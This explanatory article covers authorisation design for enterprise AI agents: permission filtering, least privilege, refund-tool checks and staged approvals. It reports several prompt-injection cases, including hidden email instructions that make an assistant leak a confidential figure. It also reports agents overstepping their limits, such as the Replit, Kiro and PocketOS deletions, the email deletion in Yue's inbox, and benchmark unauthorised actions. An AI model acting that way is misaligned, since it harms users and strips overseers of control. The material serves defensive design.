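Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, list the common causes in SharePoint. Owners set a site to public, or leave the default sharing option at "everyone". They grant access to a built-in group that contains everyone except external users. A folder or file may also have its own permissions and no longer follow those of the site above it. The two presenters work on the product, one of them in marketing, and their slides describe several remedies:

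| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission reports and access reviews | Find widely shared sites and files, and ask site owners to check them | Owners still have to make the right corrections |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Keeps chosen sites out of Copilot and agents | Direct access remains, and entitled staff lose the answers too |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to a named group, even where someone has shared single files more widely | An administrator has to choose the site and the group |
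| Data loss prevention | Stops Copilot from using data marked or recognised as sensitive | Sensitive data that the rules fail to recognise |
| Required sensitivity labels for new sites | Apply privacy and sharing settings from the start | Older sites, and wrong labels |

The middle column describes product functions. The slides also claim benefits, including that these measures reduce exposure "immediately, even before full cleanup" and let Copilot "scale safely", but they include no measurements for either. The first claim is plausible for a site that an administrator has excluded, since Copilot no longer draws on it. The second depends on the company finding the right sites and keeping its lists correct, which no product setting guarantees.

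Restricted Access Control is the better remedy for the salary spreadsheet because it limits who can open the file by any route. Restricted Content Discovery is useful as a stopgap, but if the retailer used it permanently, every employee could still open the spreadsheet, and the personnel department could not ask the assistant about it.

Generous permissions also make a compromised account more damaging. On 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an outsider who persuaded an employee to click a link could obtain emails, meeting details and company files that the employee could reach. Copilot used the employee's permissions, so the outsider in effect inherited them. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published on 4 June, rated the flaw critical,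 with a score of 6.5 out of 10. It recorded no exploitation and stated that Microsoft had already fixed the service and customers did not need to do anything.

Access-control lists could not have prevented this flaw, because the person whose account made the request was allowed to see the material, but they did limit what an attacker could take. An employee who could open only the support team's documents would have exposed much less than one who could also open the salary spreadsheet.

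### Checking everyone who will read the answer

Ordinary filters check the permissions of the person who asks, but other people may read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, argue that every document the model uses must be open to every participant. If A_d is the set of people who may open document d and P is the set of participants, the rule is

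P ⊆ A_d.

In the paper's main scenario, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, an outsider whose message contains hidden instructions. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, finds a confidential figure and adds it to the draft in disguised form. A filter that checks only Alice's permissions allows this, because she is allowed to read the figure. Alice also approves the draft, since nothing in it looks confidential. In a second scenario, an assistant working for one author inserts material into a shared document that the other authors are not allowed to see.

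These are worked examples, and Bhatt and colleagues do not report how often such attacks succeed against real products. They show that the design has this gap, but not how large the risk is. They argue for hard enforcement because defences that try to detect malicious instructions or scan the output will sometimes fail. Under the rule, the harness leaves out the confidential figure because Bob may not read it. If Alice reviews the draft, the harness may instead ask for her explicit consent to use that document. If the assistant sends emails without review, the harness excludes the document.

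The rule would help the retailer's own staff. When an employee asks an internal assistant to draft a refusal to the customer with the 41-day-old order, the readers are the employee and the customer. The assistant can use the refund policy and the customer's order record because both readers may see them, but it can't use the staff note, which the customer may not see. The employee can still read the note, decide whether to make an exception and tell the assistant the decision, so that the draft includes the outcome without the confidential criteria.

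But the rule can exclude a lot of harmless material. Outsiders can open almost none of a company's internal documents, so a draft to a supplier would need consent for nearly everything it used. The rule also applies to whole documents, even when the recipient needs only one harmless fact. A supplier may need a delivery date from a planning spreadsheet that also lists other suppliers' prices. The company could put such dates in a separate record with its own access list, but someone would have to maintain it. The paper does not measure how much useful material the rule would remove.

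### Models trained on restricted documents

Some companies fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own documents. The model absorbs information from all of them, and no filter can remove the staff note from the model when a customer asks a question. Earlier researchers have extracted training text from models word for word. Bhatt and colleagues add that a model may reveal restricted information in paraphrase, even to someone who isn't trying to extract it.

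They consider the usual defences too weak. Removing names and other personal data does not hide a confidential strategy. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, normally protects one record at a time, but information about the strategy may be spread over hundreds of related documents. Protecting them all together would make the model much less useful. They therefore propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to open every document in its training set.

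This forces a choice between more documents and more users. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 documents and 500 employees. All employees may open 600 documents, the 60 support employees may open another 300, and ten managers within support may open the last 100. The retailer could train any of these models:

| Users | Training documents | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 employees | 600 | 300,000 |
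| The 60 support employees | 900 | 54,000 |
| The ten managers | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Each row is a biclique, a set of people and a set of documents in which every person may open every document. An administrator who already knows the intended users can collect every document that all of them may open. If the administrator has no preference, the method in the paper looks for the biclique with the largest product in the last column, subject to minimum sizes. An exact search is very slow for large companies, so a shortcut starts from each distinct access-control list in turn. It gathers every document open to everyone on the list, then adds anyone else who may open all of those documents.

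The largest product may not give the most useful model. In the example, it selects the model for all employees, which leaves out the 300 support documents that a support assistant needs most. The retailer should specify the intended users itself.

Microsoft has put an initial version of this method into Copilot Tuning, which large companies use to fine-tune models on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues report the deployment but no results, such as how many documents companies had to leave out or whether the models remained useful. They leave changing and incorrect access-control lists to future work. If an employee loses access to one training document, the rule requires the company to withdraw the model from that employee or train a new one. If the salary spreadsheet is open to everyone by mistake, the method will include it in the model for all 500 employees.

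Bhatt and colleagues think fine-tuning is the better way to give a model a company's specialised knowledge, with retrieval as a supplement. But the retailer should prefer retrieval for refund rules, because it can then change the 30-day limit in one place and check permissions for each question.

### When two employees get different answers

Even a correct filter gives different people different answers. Priya and Tom both work in the retailer's support team and ask the internal assistant whether they can refund a 41-day-old order for a customer who was in hospital. Priya's answer comes from the staff note, which allows an exception. Tom joined yesterday and the index does not yet list him as a reader of the note, so the assistant finds only the public policy and tells him no. Both answers cite real documents correctly, and neither employee has reason to suspect that a source is missing.

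Besides delays, sharing links can also cause this problem. Microsoft says the SharePoint program in Azure AI Search does not support links that open a file to everyone in the organisation, so Tom might open the staff note through such a link and still never get it from the assistant.

The register can prevent the worst result. If the permission filter removes the source that the register names, here the staff note, the harness should pass the question to a person instead of letting the model answer from the next-best document. For an ordinary document like this one, it can also tell Tom that he lacks access and whom to ask. For a document whose existence is secret, such as a plan to close a warehouse, the harness should reply as it would if no source existed, although the employee then gets no explanation.

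Finding the cause afterwards takes preparation. Microsoft acknowledges that these searches are hard to debug because the results depend on the user, and a preview feature lets authorised administrators repeat a search without the permission filter. The retailer's log should record the user identity and groups the filter applied and the documents returned. Before launch, the retailer can also create a test account for each role, such as customer, new employee and manager, and ask the assistant the same questions from each account.

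## Granting permission for each kind of action

The retailer needs separate permissions for looking up an order and for paying a refund. Security designers usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program or person should get only the access the task needs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces this principle to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

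Companies mostly grant access by role. Everyone in the support team gets every permission that support work might require, because deciding permissions for each task would take too long. This works tolerably well for people. An employee whose job is to answer emails will not normally delete the order database, even with permission to do so. But an agent chooses its own steps, so it may use a permission that nobody expected it to need. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, which is known as prompt injection.

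*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. The assistant signs in with an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. One common type of token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A read-only token for a single repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write permission.

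An agent can also have more authority than the person it is serving. The assistant's credentials give it access to every order in the database, so a customer could ask for a neighbour's order and get it unless the lookup function uses the customer's sign-in to limit which orders it returns. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

### Where access can be narrowed

The retailer can restrict its assistant at several levels:

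| Level | Restriction for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model sees the refund tool only when the customer has asked about a refund |
| Single call | The software checks each refund call when the model makes it, even if an earlier one passed |
| Arguments | The order must belong to the customer, and the amount has a limit |
| Returned data | The order lookup returns the price and delivery date, but no card details |
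| Delegation | A sub-agent that summarises the conversation gets no refund tool |

Researchers have built software for most of these levels. AgenTRIM limits the tools an agent can see at each step, and Progent checks tool calls against a written policy (both mentioned in Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Other designs restrict where data can go after a tool returns it.

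Hiding a tool is useful but weak on its own. If the agent can run commands on a computer and read a password stored there, it can contact the payment provider directly, without the refund tool. The password therefore needs limits too.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that software should decide whether to allow each call when it is made, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start. The decision has to account for the whole chain of user, company, main agent, any sub-agents and tool. Authority should stay the same or shrink as it passes down this chain. For example, a sub-agent that the retailer's assistant starts should never be able to refund more than the assistant can.

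### Combining the limits

Let U be the actions the user is entitled to bring about, R the most that the agent's role allows, and T what the current task needs. The agent's effective permissions are

P = U ∩ R ∩ T,

provided that P contains no prohibited combination. Noyan's design supplies the role limit (the "ceiling"), the task's needs and the prohibitions. The user's rights have to be in the formula as well, because without them the assistant remains a confused deputy.

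Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The customer may see their own orders and receive any refund due under the policy. The assistant's role allows it to read all orders, issue refunds and email customers. The task needs only the tracking record for one order, so P contains only permission to read that record. If the customer then asks for a refund, the harness works out T again and P now includes the refund tool. If Priya from the support team had asked about the parcel, U would have covered every customer's orders, but T would still have limited the assistant to this one order.

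A prohibition prevents an agent from holding certain permissions together, even though each may be harmless alone. The best-known example is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious email, follow its instructions and send the company's data to a stranger. When an agent has a prohibited combination, Noyan's software removes a permission chosen in advance. In every department of his example company except Data and Analytics, an agent that can query the database loses the ability to make web requests. The retailer's assistant has to send emails, but the software could let it email only the address in the customer's account.

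Combinations can also be spread over several agents. Suppose one of the retailer's agents updates customers' bank details and another pays refunds to the account on file. Neither can steal money alone, but an attacker who manipulates the first can redirect the second's payments. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes finding such paths by drawing a graph of the agents, with a link wherever one can write something another reads or two can communicate. The paper is theoretical, but even a small retailer could draw the graph by hand.

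### A policy for the refund tool

The refund function accepts an order number and an amount. Before it contacts the payment provider, it checks that:

- the order belongs to the signed-in customer;
- the delivery date is within the limit stored in the register;
- the amount is at most $200 and, together with earlier refunds for the order, does not exceed the price paid;
- the money will go back to the original payment method.

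The model can't change the customer's bank details, because the function has no argument for them and the retailer's credential with the payment provider doesn't allow it. If a check fails, or can't run because the order database is down, the function pays nothing. Here are three calls the model might write:

| Call | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 for order 1042 | The customer's own order, which cost $60 and arrived 12 days ago; no earlier refund | Paid |
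| Refund $60 for order 1043 | Another customer's order | Rejected with "order not found" |
| Refund $180 for order 977 to a new bank account | The customer's own order, which arrived 41 days ago | Rejected: the function does not accept an account number |

The message "order not found" does not tell a stranger that order 1043 exists. After the rejection for order 977, the model may try again without the account number. The function then rejects the call because 41 days is over the limit, and the assistant can give the customer that reason.

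Without the running total, the model could refund $60 for order 1042 four times, and each call would look correct by itself. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on accumulated actions as one of the main gaps in current systems. The retailer should also cap the assistant's total refunds per day, which limits the damage if a programmer made a mistake in one of the checks.

A refund can pass these checks and still be wrong. If the customer wore the shoes from order 1042 for a week, the function will still issue the refund because the database doesn't show that they are no longer "unused". For cases like this, and for amounts above $200, the software can hold the refund until a person approves it.

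### How often agents exceed their instructions

A policy in the refund function stops the assistant from refunding another customer's order, but it doesn't show how often the assistant would try. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their users' instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task lists what counts as success and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its authorisation, even if it also finds the error.

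The test environment deliberately left unauthorised actions possible. An agent told to look for an error on the forum could also post there. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents stay within their instructions without enforcement. It can't show how often a system with working permission checks would do something unauthorised.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate for single configurations ranged from 10.5% (with GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (with GLM 5.3). More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took unauthorised actions in about 14% of runs on two harnesses and 18.9% on the third. Unauthorised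 actions were about as common in successful runs (19.1%), so a retailer that checked only whether customers got their refunds would miss them.

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. This goes too far, because the tasks are based on known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent, so ordinary office requests may produce fewer violations. The true rate on these tasks could also be higher than 19.2%, since the judges looked only for actions listed in advance.

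Most of the pressures involved no attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Defences against prompt injection would leave much of this problem unsolved for the retailer.

Agents could also ask the simulated user a question. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. But it doesn't establish that asking reduced overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. A model may be more likely to ask when the limit is obvious, and it might have respected that limit anyway. Asking could also help directly, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed. To separate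 these explanations, researchers would need to make agents ask in a random selection of runs.

### Predicting what each task needs

The retailer's assistant handles only a few kinds of request, so someone can list the permissions for each by hand. A general office agent needs software to work out T from the wording of each request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested two ways of doing this on 600 invented requests at a fictional software company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. He trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he gave Claude Haiku 4.5 six examples in its prompt.

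| Share of test requests | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one permission wrongly granted | 23% | 42% |
| At least one permission wrongly denied | 21% | 11% |

The small model left agents with less unnecessary access, but it would have stopped or delayed about twice as many tasks.

Noyan also measured how much access each control removed. He gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the middle group 2 and the safest 1, for a total of 31 across all 15 permissions. Role ceilings removed 27.9% of this total. Adding the small model, with slightly stricter settings, raised the figure to 84.4%. This supports task-specific permissions over role-wide ones, but the score also rises when the software removes useful permissions, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. With the settings that produced 84.4%, 23% of requests lacked a permission they needed.

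Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a deployable system should wrongly deny permissions on fewer than 10% of requests, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be correct, averaged over the 15 types. No setting of either model met both conditions. He blames the permission definitions more than the models. For instance, "read the database" is a single permission whether the data is harmless or highly sensitive. It accounted for a third of the small model's excess access by weight, and he recommends splitting it. The refund policy above similarly replaces "issue refunds" with "refund this customer's eligible orders up to $200".

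The prohibitions had no effect when used with the small model, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the model to test the prohibitions as a backup. They reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% of legitimate requests in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. All 28 blocked requests in Data and Analytics needed web access. The software removed web access because agents there could also open uploaded files, although none of these requests involved an uploaded file.

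A better rule would let the agent hold both permissions and block it only when it tries to use the second after the first. Of the 57 requests blocked across the three departments, 56 didn't use both permissions, so this rule would have allowed them. Noyan has not tested the rule, and all his results come from one invented company.

### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An agent with several permitted tools for the same job may choose one that is more powerful than necessary. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether labels help prevent this, using 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the normal personnel software or write directly to the database, bypassing the software's checks. The first call to each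 ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B turned to a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of scenarios. When each tool's description included its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10, the share fell to 19.1%, the largest drop among the eight models. Labels about response time, which served as a control, didn't reduce the share for any model.

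Much of the improvement from privilege labels was only a delay in using powerful tools. With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. It completed 21.5% of scenarios without a powerful tool, hardly more than the 18.8% it completed that way when there were no labels. When Parkinson and colleagues added an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level, the figure rose to 51.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

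Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the extra instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, usually because it stopped after the errors and reported them. For the retailer, the simplest solution is to leave powerful tools out of the assistant. If a task needs one, a label is easy to add and may help, but the software still has to enforce the limit.

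### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site, the agent wiped his production database, which held live data, and destroyed more than 1,200 records. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and Lemkin had told the agent so 11 times. The agent had concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. Its write access to the production database was more access than it needed. During the freeze it needed at most read access, and it could have tested its fix on a copy.

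In December 2025, a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was down for 13 hours in an incident involving Kiro, the company's own coding tool. According to The Standard, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that employees described AI tools as having the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had also not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

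Amazon disputes this report. It attributes the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

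The accounts differ on how serious the incident was and whether to blame the AI, but they agree that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its statement, Amazon argues that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or without one. That is true, and it is a reason to restrict the role whoever uses it. Amazon doesn't say in the statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If it did, the excessive permission became dangerous because an agent used it in a way the engineer might not have.

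In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Press reports sometimes misstate which company supplied which product. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), for example, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is Anysphere's product. The people involved have described whose credential the agent used.

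An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data using an access token created for another purpose. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says he had created the token to add and remove web domains on Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It looked for another token, found Crane's in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request, which also removed the backups stored in that volume. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Neither account suggests that anyone had given the agent the token for this task.

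Crane says he didn't know, and Railway didn't warn him, that a token for managing domains could also delete data. A token limited to domains, or to the test environment, would have prevented the loss. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup before he wrote his post, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting anything and is making it easier to restrict tokens.

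Instructions against destructive actions didn't stop the agent, which quoted one of them when Crane asked for an explanation. A shorter list of tools in the harness might not have stopped it either, because it could read files and send its own web requests. The retailer should therefore store its payment credential where the model can't read it and have the payment provider restrict the credential to refunds.

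### When narrow permissions block legitimate work

Narrow permissions will sometimes stop an assistant from doing something useful. In Noyan's experiment, a model that predicted permissions left out something needed for about one request in five. People who often run into such refusals may ask for broader access or approve every request for it, leaving the company with the permissions it was trying to avoid.

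How strict to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a task needs a certain permission with probability p, and wrongly denying it costs h. If the software grants the permission, the agent misuses it with probability r and the company loses L. Granting is worthwhile when p × h is greater than r × L, that is, when

p > rL / h.

In an invented example, a handover costs $6 and the misuse rate is one in 1,000. If a cap limits the possible loss to $180, the retailer should grant the refund permission when there is more than a 3% chance that the task needs it. With no cap and a possible loss of $6,000, the threshold rises to 100%, so the software should never grant the permission automatically. A strict limit on the amount therefore lets the retailer allow the assistant to use the tool in more cases. Noyan's recommended settings follow a similar logic, requiring the small model to be at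 least 80% confident before granting one of the riskiest permissions, but only 40% confident for the safest.

A company can also find out what a rule would block before enforcing it. In the observe-only mode of Noyan's design, the agent keeps all the permissions of its role, and the software logs each call that the narrower rule would have refused. The retailer could do this for order lookups for a few weeks and then correct the rule. This would be a bad way to test the refund policy, because wrongful refunds would go through during the test.

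*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which the agent starts with a few permissions and can request others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by the owner. If it keeps needing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner is prompted to consider adding it permanently. The paper has no test results for this design. A harmful request could also become routine if the owner approved it without checking it. For the retailer, a monthly list of rejected calls, with the reason for each, would be enough to show which limits are too tight.

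## Preparing an action before committing it

When a refund needs a person's approval, the assistant can still prepare it by looking up the order, working out the amount and writing the payment request. This preparation leaves the outside world unchanged. The refund is committed when the money moves, and until then the harness holds it as a staged action that staff can discard.

Holding actions back costs time, so the retailer should do it mainly where it could not undo a mistake.

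### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of agents by what it takes to undo them. For the retailer, the classes look like this:

| Class | How to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing to undo | Looking up an order |
| Reversible | An exact opposite action | Marking an order "return expected", then removing the mark |
| Compensable | A later action that offsets the effect, often at a cost | Booking a courier, then cancelling for a fee |
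| Irreversible | No remedy, or one that costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a customer's complaint |

Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible. The retailer may be able to cancel a refund before the provider sends it, but afterwards can only ask the customer to return the money.

The same tool call can belong to different classes. Deleting a file is reversible if the retailer has a recent backup that the assistant can't reach, and irreversible if it has none. PocketOS had backups, but they were in the volume that the agent deleted. The harness therefore can't infer the class from the tool's name. It has to check whether a usable backup exists, and treat the deletion as irreversible if it can't confirm one.

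Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent can adapt to a changed request only as far as it can undo what it has already done. They describe a task by the ratio

ρ = (read-only and reversible tools) / (all tools).

An assistant that can look up orders, search policies, mark orders, pay refunds and send emails has ρ = 3/5. This is only a rough guide because it ignores how often the assistant uses each tool and how much damage each can do. The practical advice to leave irreversible steps until last does not depend on the ratio.

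### One refund from request to receipt

The customer whose $180 order arrived 41 days ago explains that a hospital stay delayed the refund request. The refund function would normally reject the payment, but it accepts an exception that support staff have approved under the staff note.

| Time | Step | The refund for order 977 |
|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | Prepare the exact arguments | $180, to the original card |
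| 16:40 | Show the predicted effect | Total refunded on this order rises from $0 to $180 |
| 16:40 | Record the state relied on | Delivered 10 August; no earlier refund; staff note, version 7 |
| 16:50 | Obtain approval for this payload | Priya approves it, valid until 17:50 |
| 16:51 | Recheck the conditions | Order, staff note and approval unchanged |
| 16:51 | Execute once | The provider pays $180 |
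| 16:51 | Record the result | Provider's receipt number, amount and time |

Ordinary software should produce the preview from the call's arguments. If the model wrote the preview, it might show $18 while the call paid $180. Even an accurate preview helps only if Priya reads it carefully.

Her approval must apply to these arguments and no others. The harness can ensure this with a hash, a function H that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It stores H(a) for the approved arguments a, together with the facts s that the decision relied on. The payment runs only if

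H(a_now) = H(a_approved) and s_now = s_approved,

and if the approval is still valid and nobody has used it before. Changing $180 to $181 changes the fingerprint, so the payment needs a new approval.

Suppose the payment provider is unavailable until 17:10. At 17:00 the head of customer service issues version 8 of the staff note, which requires a manager's approval for exceptions above $150. The order, the amount and the card haven't changed, so a check of the order alone would let the payment through. The recheck finds that the rule about who may approve exceptions has changed and stops the payment. The harness then sends the staged refund to a manager.

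The retailer also has to decide whether a new rule applies to refunds that staff have already approved. If version 8 covers only approvals given from 17:00 onwards, Priya's approval still counts. The decision belongs in the register, next to the dates on which each rule applies.

A recheck can also be too strict. If version 8 had only corrected a spelling mistake, comparing version numbers would have blocked the refund unnecessarily. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports this problem in tests that tied an approval to a whole record, so that a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. In another test, counters covering a whole service blocked nine harmless actions, while checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine. The harness should therefore record the specific rule and facts behind the decision.

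### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw, the open-source harness the agent ran on, compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, and that her instruction got lost. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

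This is her own brief account, but the design was weak whatever the exact cause. Her rule existed only as text in the model's input, while the tools for deleting email stayed enabled throughout. If the harness had staged every deletion for her approval, the agent could have lost the rule and produced nothing worse than a long list for her to review. The software also needed a way to stop the agent without going through the model.

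### What an approval covers

When Priya approves the wording of an email, she has not approved sending it or making the payment it mentions. Sending also involves a recipient, attachments and a time, any of which may change after she reads the draft. If the email says "We have refunded $180", the harness should send it only after the provider has confirmed the refund.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about mismatches between what a person or policy had approved and what an agent product then did. In 12, the approval never covered the action. One version of Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. An OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and the agent would still run it after someone had rewritten it. The vendors have fixed all 17. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, so the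 collection shows how approvals fail but not how often they fail across products.

The approval step in LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a similar gap. It pauses the agent when the model requests an action and, once the action is approved, runs it without checking whether the facts have changed. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant records during the pause in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending actions without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28. The model could not have caught the changes because it had no turn between the approval and the action.

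In another experiment, models did have a chance to notice. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and the experimenter withdrew or altered one of these partway through. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when nothing else stopped it:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
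| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since they had no way to detect some changes. But they also often missed changes they could have found by rereading a record. The retailer should tell the assistant promptly when an approval lapses, to avoid wasted attempts, and still have the software check the approval before payment.

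A check can also go wrong by combining two approvals. Suppose Priya approved the refund under version 7 of the staff note, and a manager approved it under version 8 but then withdrew. A careless program asks whether any approval is still active and finds Priya's. It then asks whether any approval refers to the current note and finds the manager's. Both answers are yes, but nobody's active approval covers the refund under version 8. One approval J has to satisfy every condition c:

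∃J ∀c: J satisfies c.

The faulty program checks only that each condition c is satisfied by some approval J (∀c ∃J), so a different approval can satisfy each condition. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in constructed cases, not in the published advisories.

### Reserving one exact effect

Even after a careful recheck, someone may withdraw the approval before the payment runs. Checking in one program and then calling another to make the payment leaves this gap open. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to close it. The first is to check a single-use permit, mark it as used and carry out the action in one transaction, so that either all three happen or none does. The second is to have the system that carries out the action redeem the permit itself.

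When different services hold the approval and the record, Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, uses a reservation. The approval service issues a permit for one exact action, which works once and expires after a time τ. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same step. If each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the action can happen no later than

τ + 2ε

after the permit's issue. With a one-second expiry and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. Withdrawing the approval during this period does not cancel the permit, so a short expiry matters.

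The tests compared the reservation design with a program that checked both services just before making the change. That program caught approvals withdrawn before its check but missed those withdrawn afterward, while the reservation design stopped the change in both cases. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. However, every withdrawal in these tests came before the permit was issued, and Santos-Grueiro tested later withdrawals only with a simulated clock.

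*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any policy change immediately cancels all open reservations. This works because one system keeps the policy version, the reservations and the record of actions in a single order. Zhu and Wang tested the mechanism on 48 pairs of workflows, each consisting of a legitimate workflow and one that had drifted from the approved task. It completed every legitimate workflow and stopped every drifted one, including five that relied on outdated versions. A simple list of allowed actions let 33 of the drifted workflows reach a forbidden state. Reserving an action took a median of 22 microseconds and committing it took 42, excluding network and model time. Zhu and Wang constructed the cases to fit their formal model, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism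 works as designed, but not how it would perform in a real company.

The retailer can use the stricter rule for its own database, but its payment provider will not redeem the retailer's permits. For the payment, the retailer can instead mark the reservation as used and send the payment immediately afterwards. A policy change in the fraction of a second between these steps would come too late to stop this refund, but that risk is tolerable for $180.

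### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose the provider pays the $180 but its reply gets lost on the network. The harness receives only an error. If it retries, the customer may receive $360, and if it gives up, the log may record a failure for a refund that went through.

An idempotency key solves this. It is a unique identifier that the harness sends with the payment request. The provider stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without paying again. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. (Zhai and colleagues use the word for their read-only class.)

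The harness should create the idempotency key when it stages the refund, and reuse it for every attempt. If the model made up a new key each time it repeated a tool call, the provider would treat each call as a new refund. Two separate refunds on one order, such as for two damaged items, need different keys. Reusing a key with a different amount should cause an error. Zhu and Wang's system works this way, returning the old receipt for an exact retry and rejecting a conflicting one.

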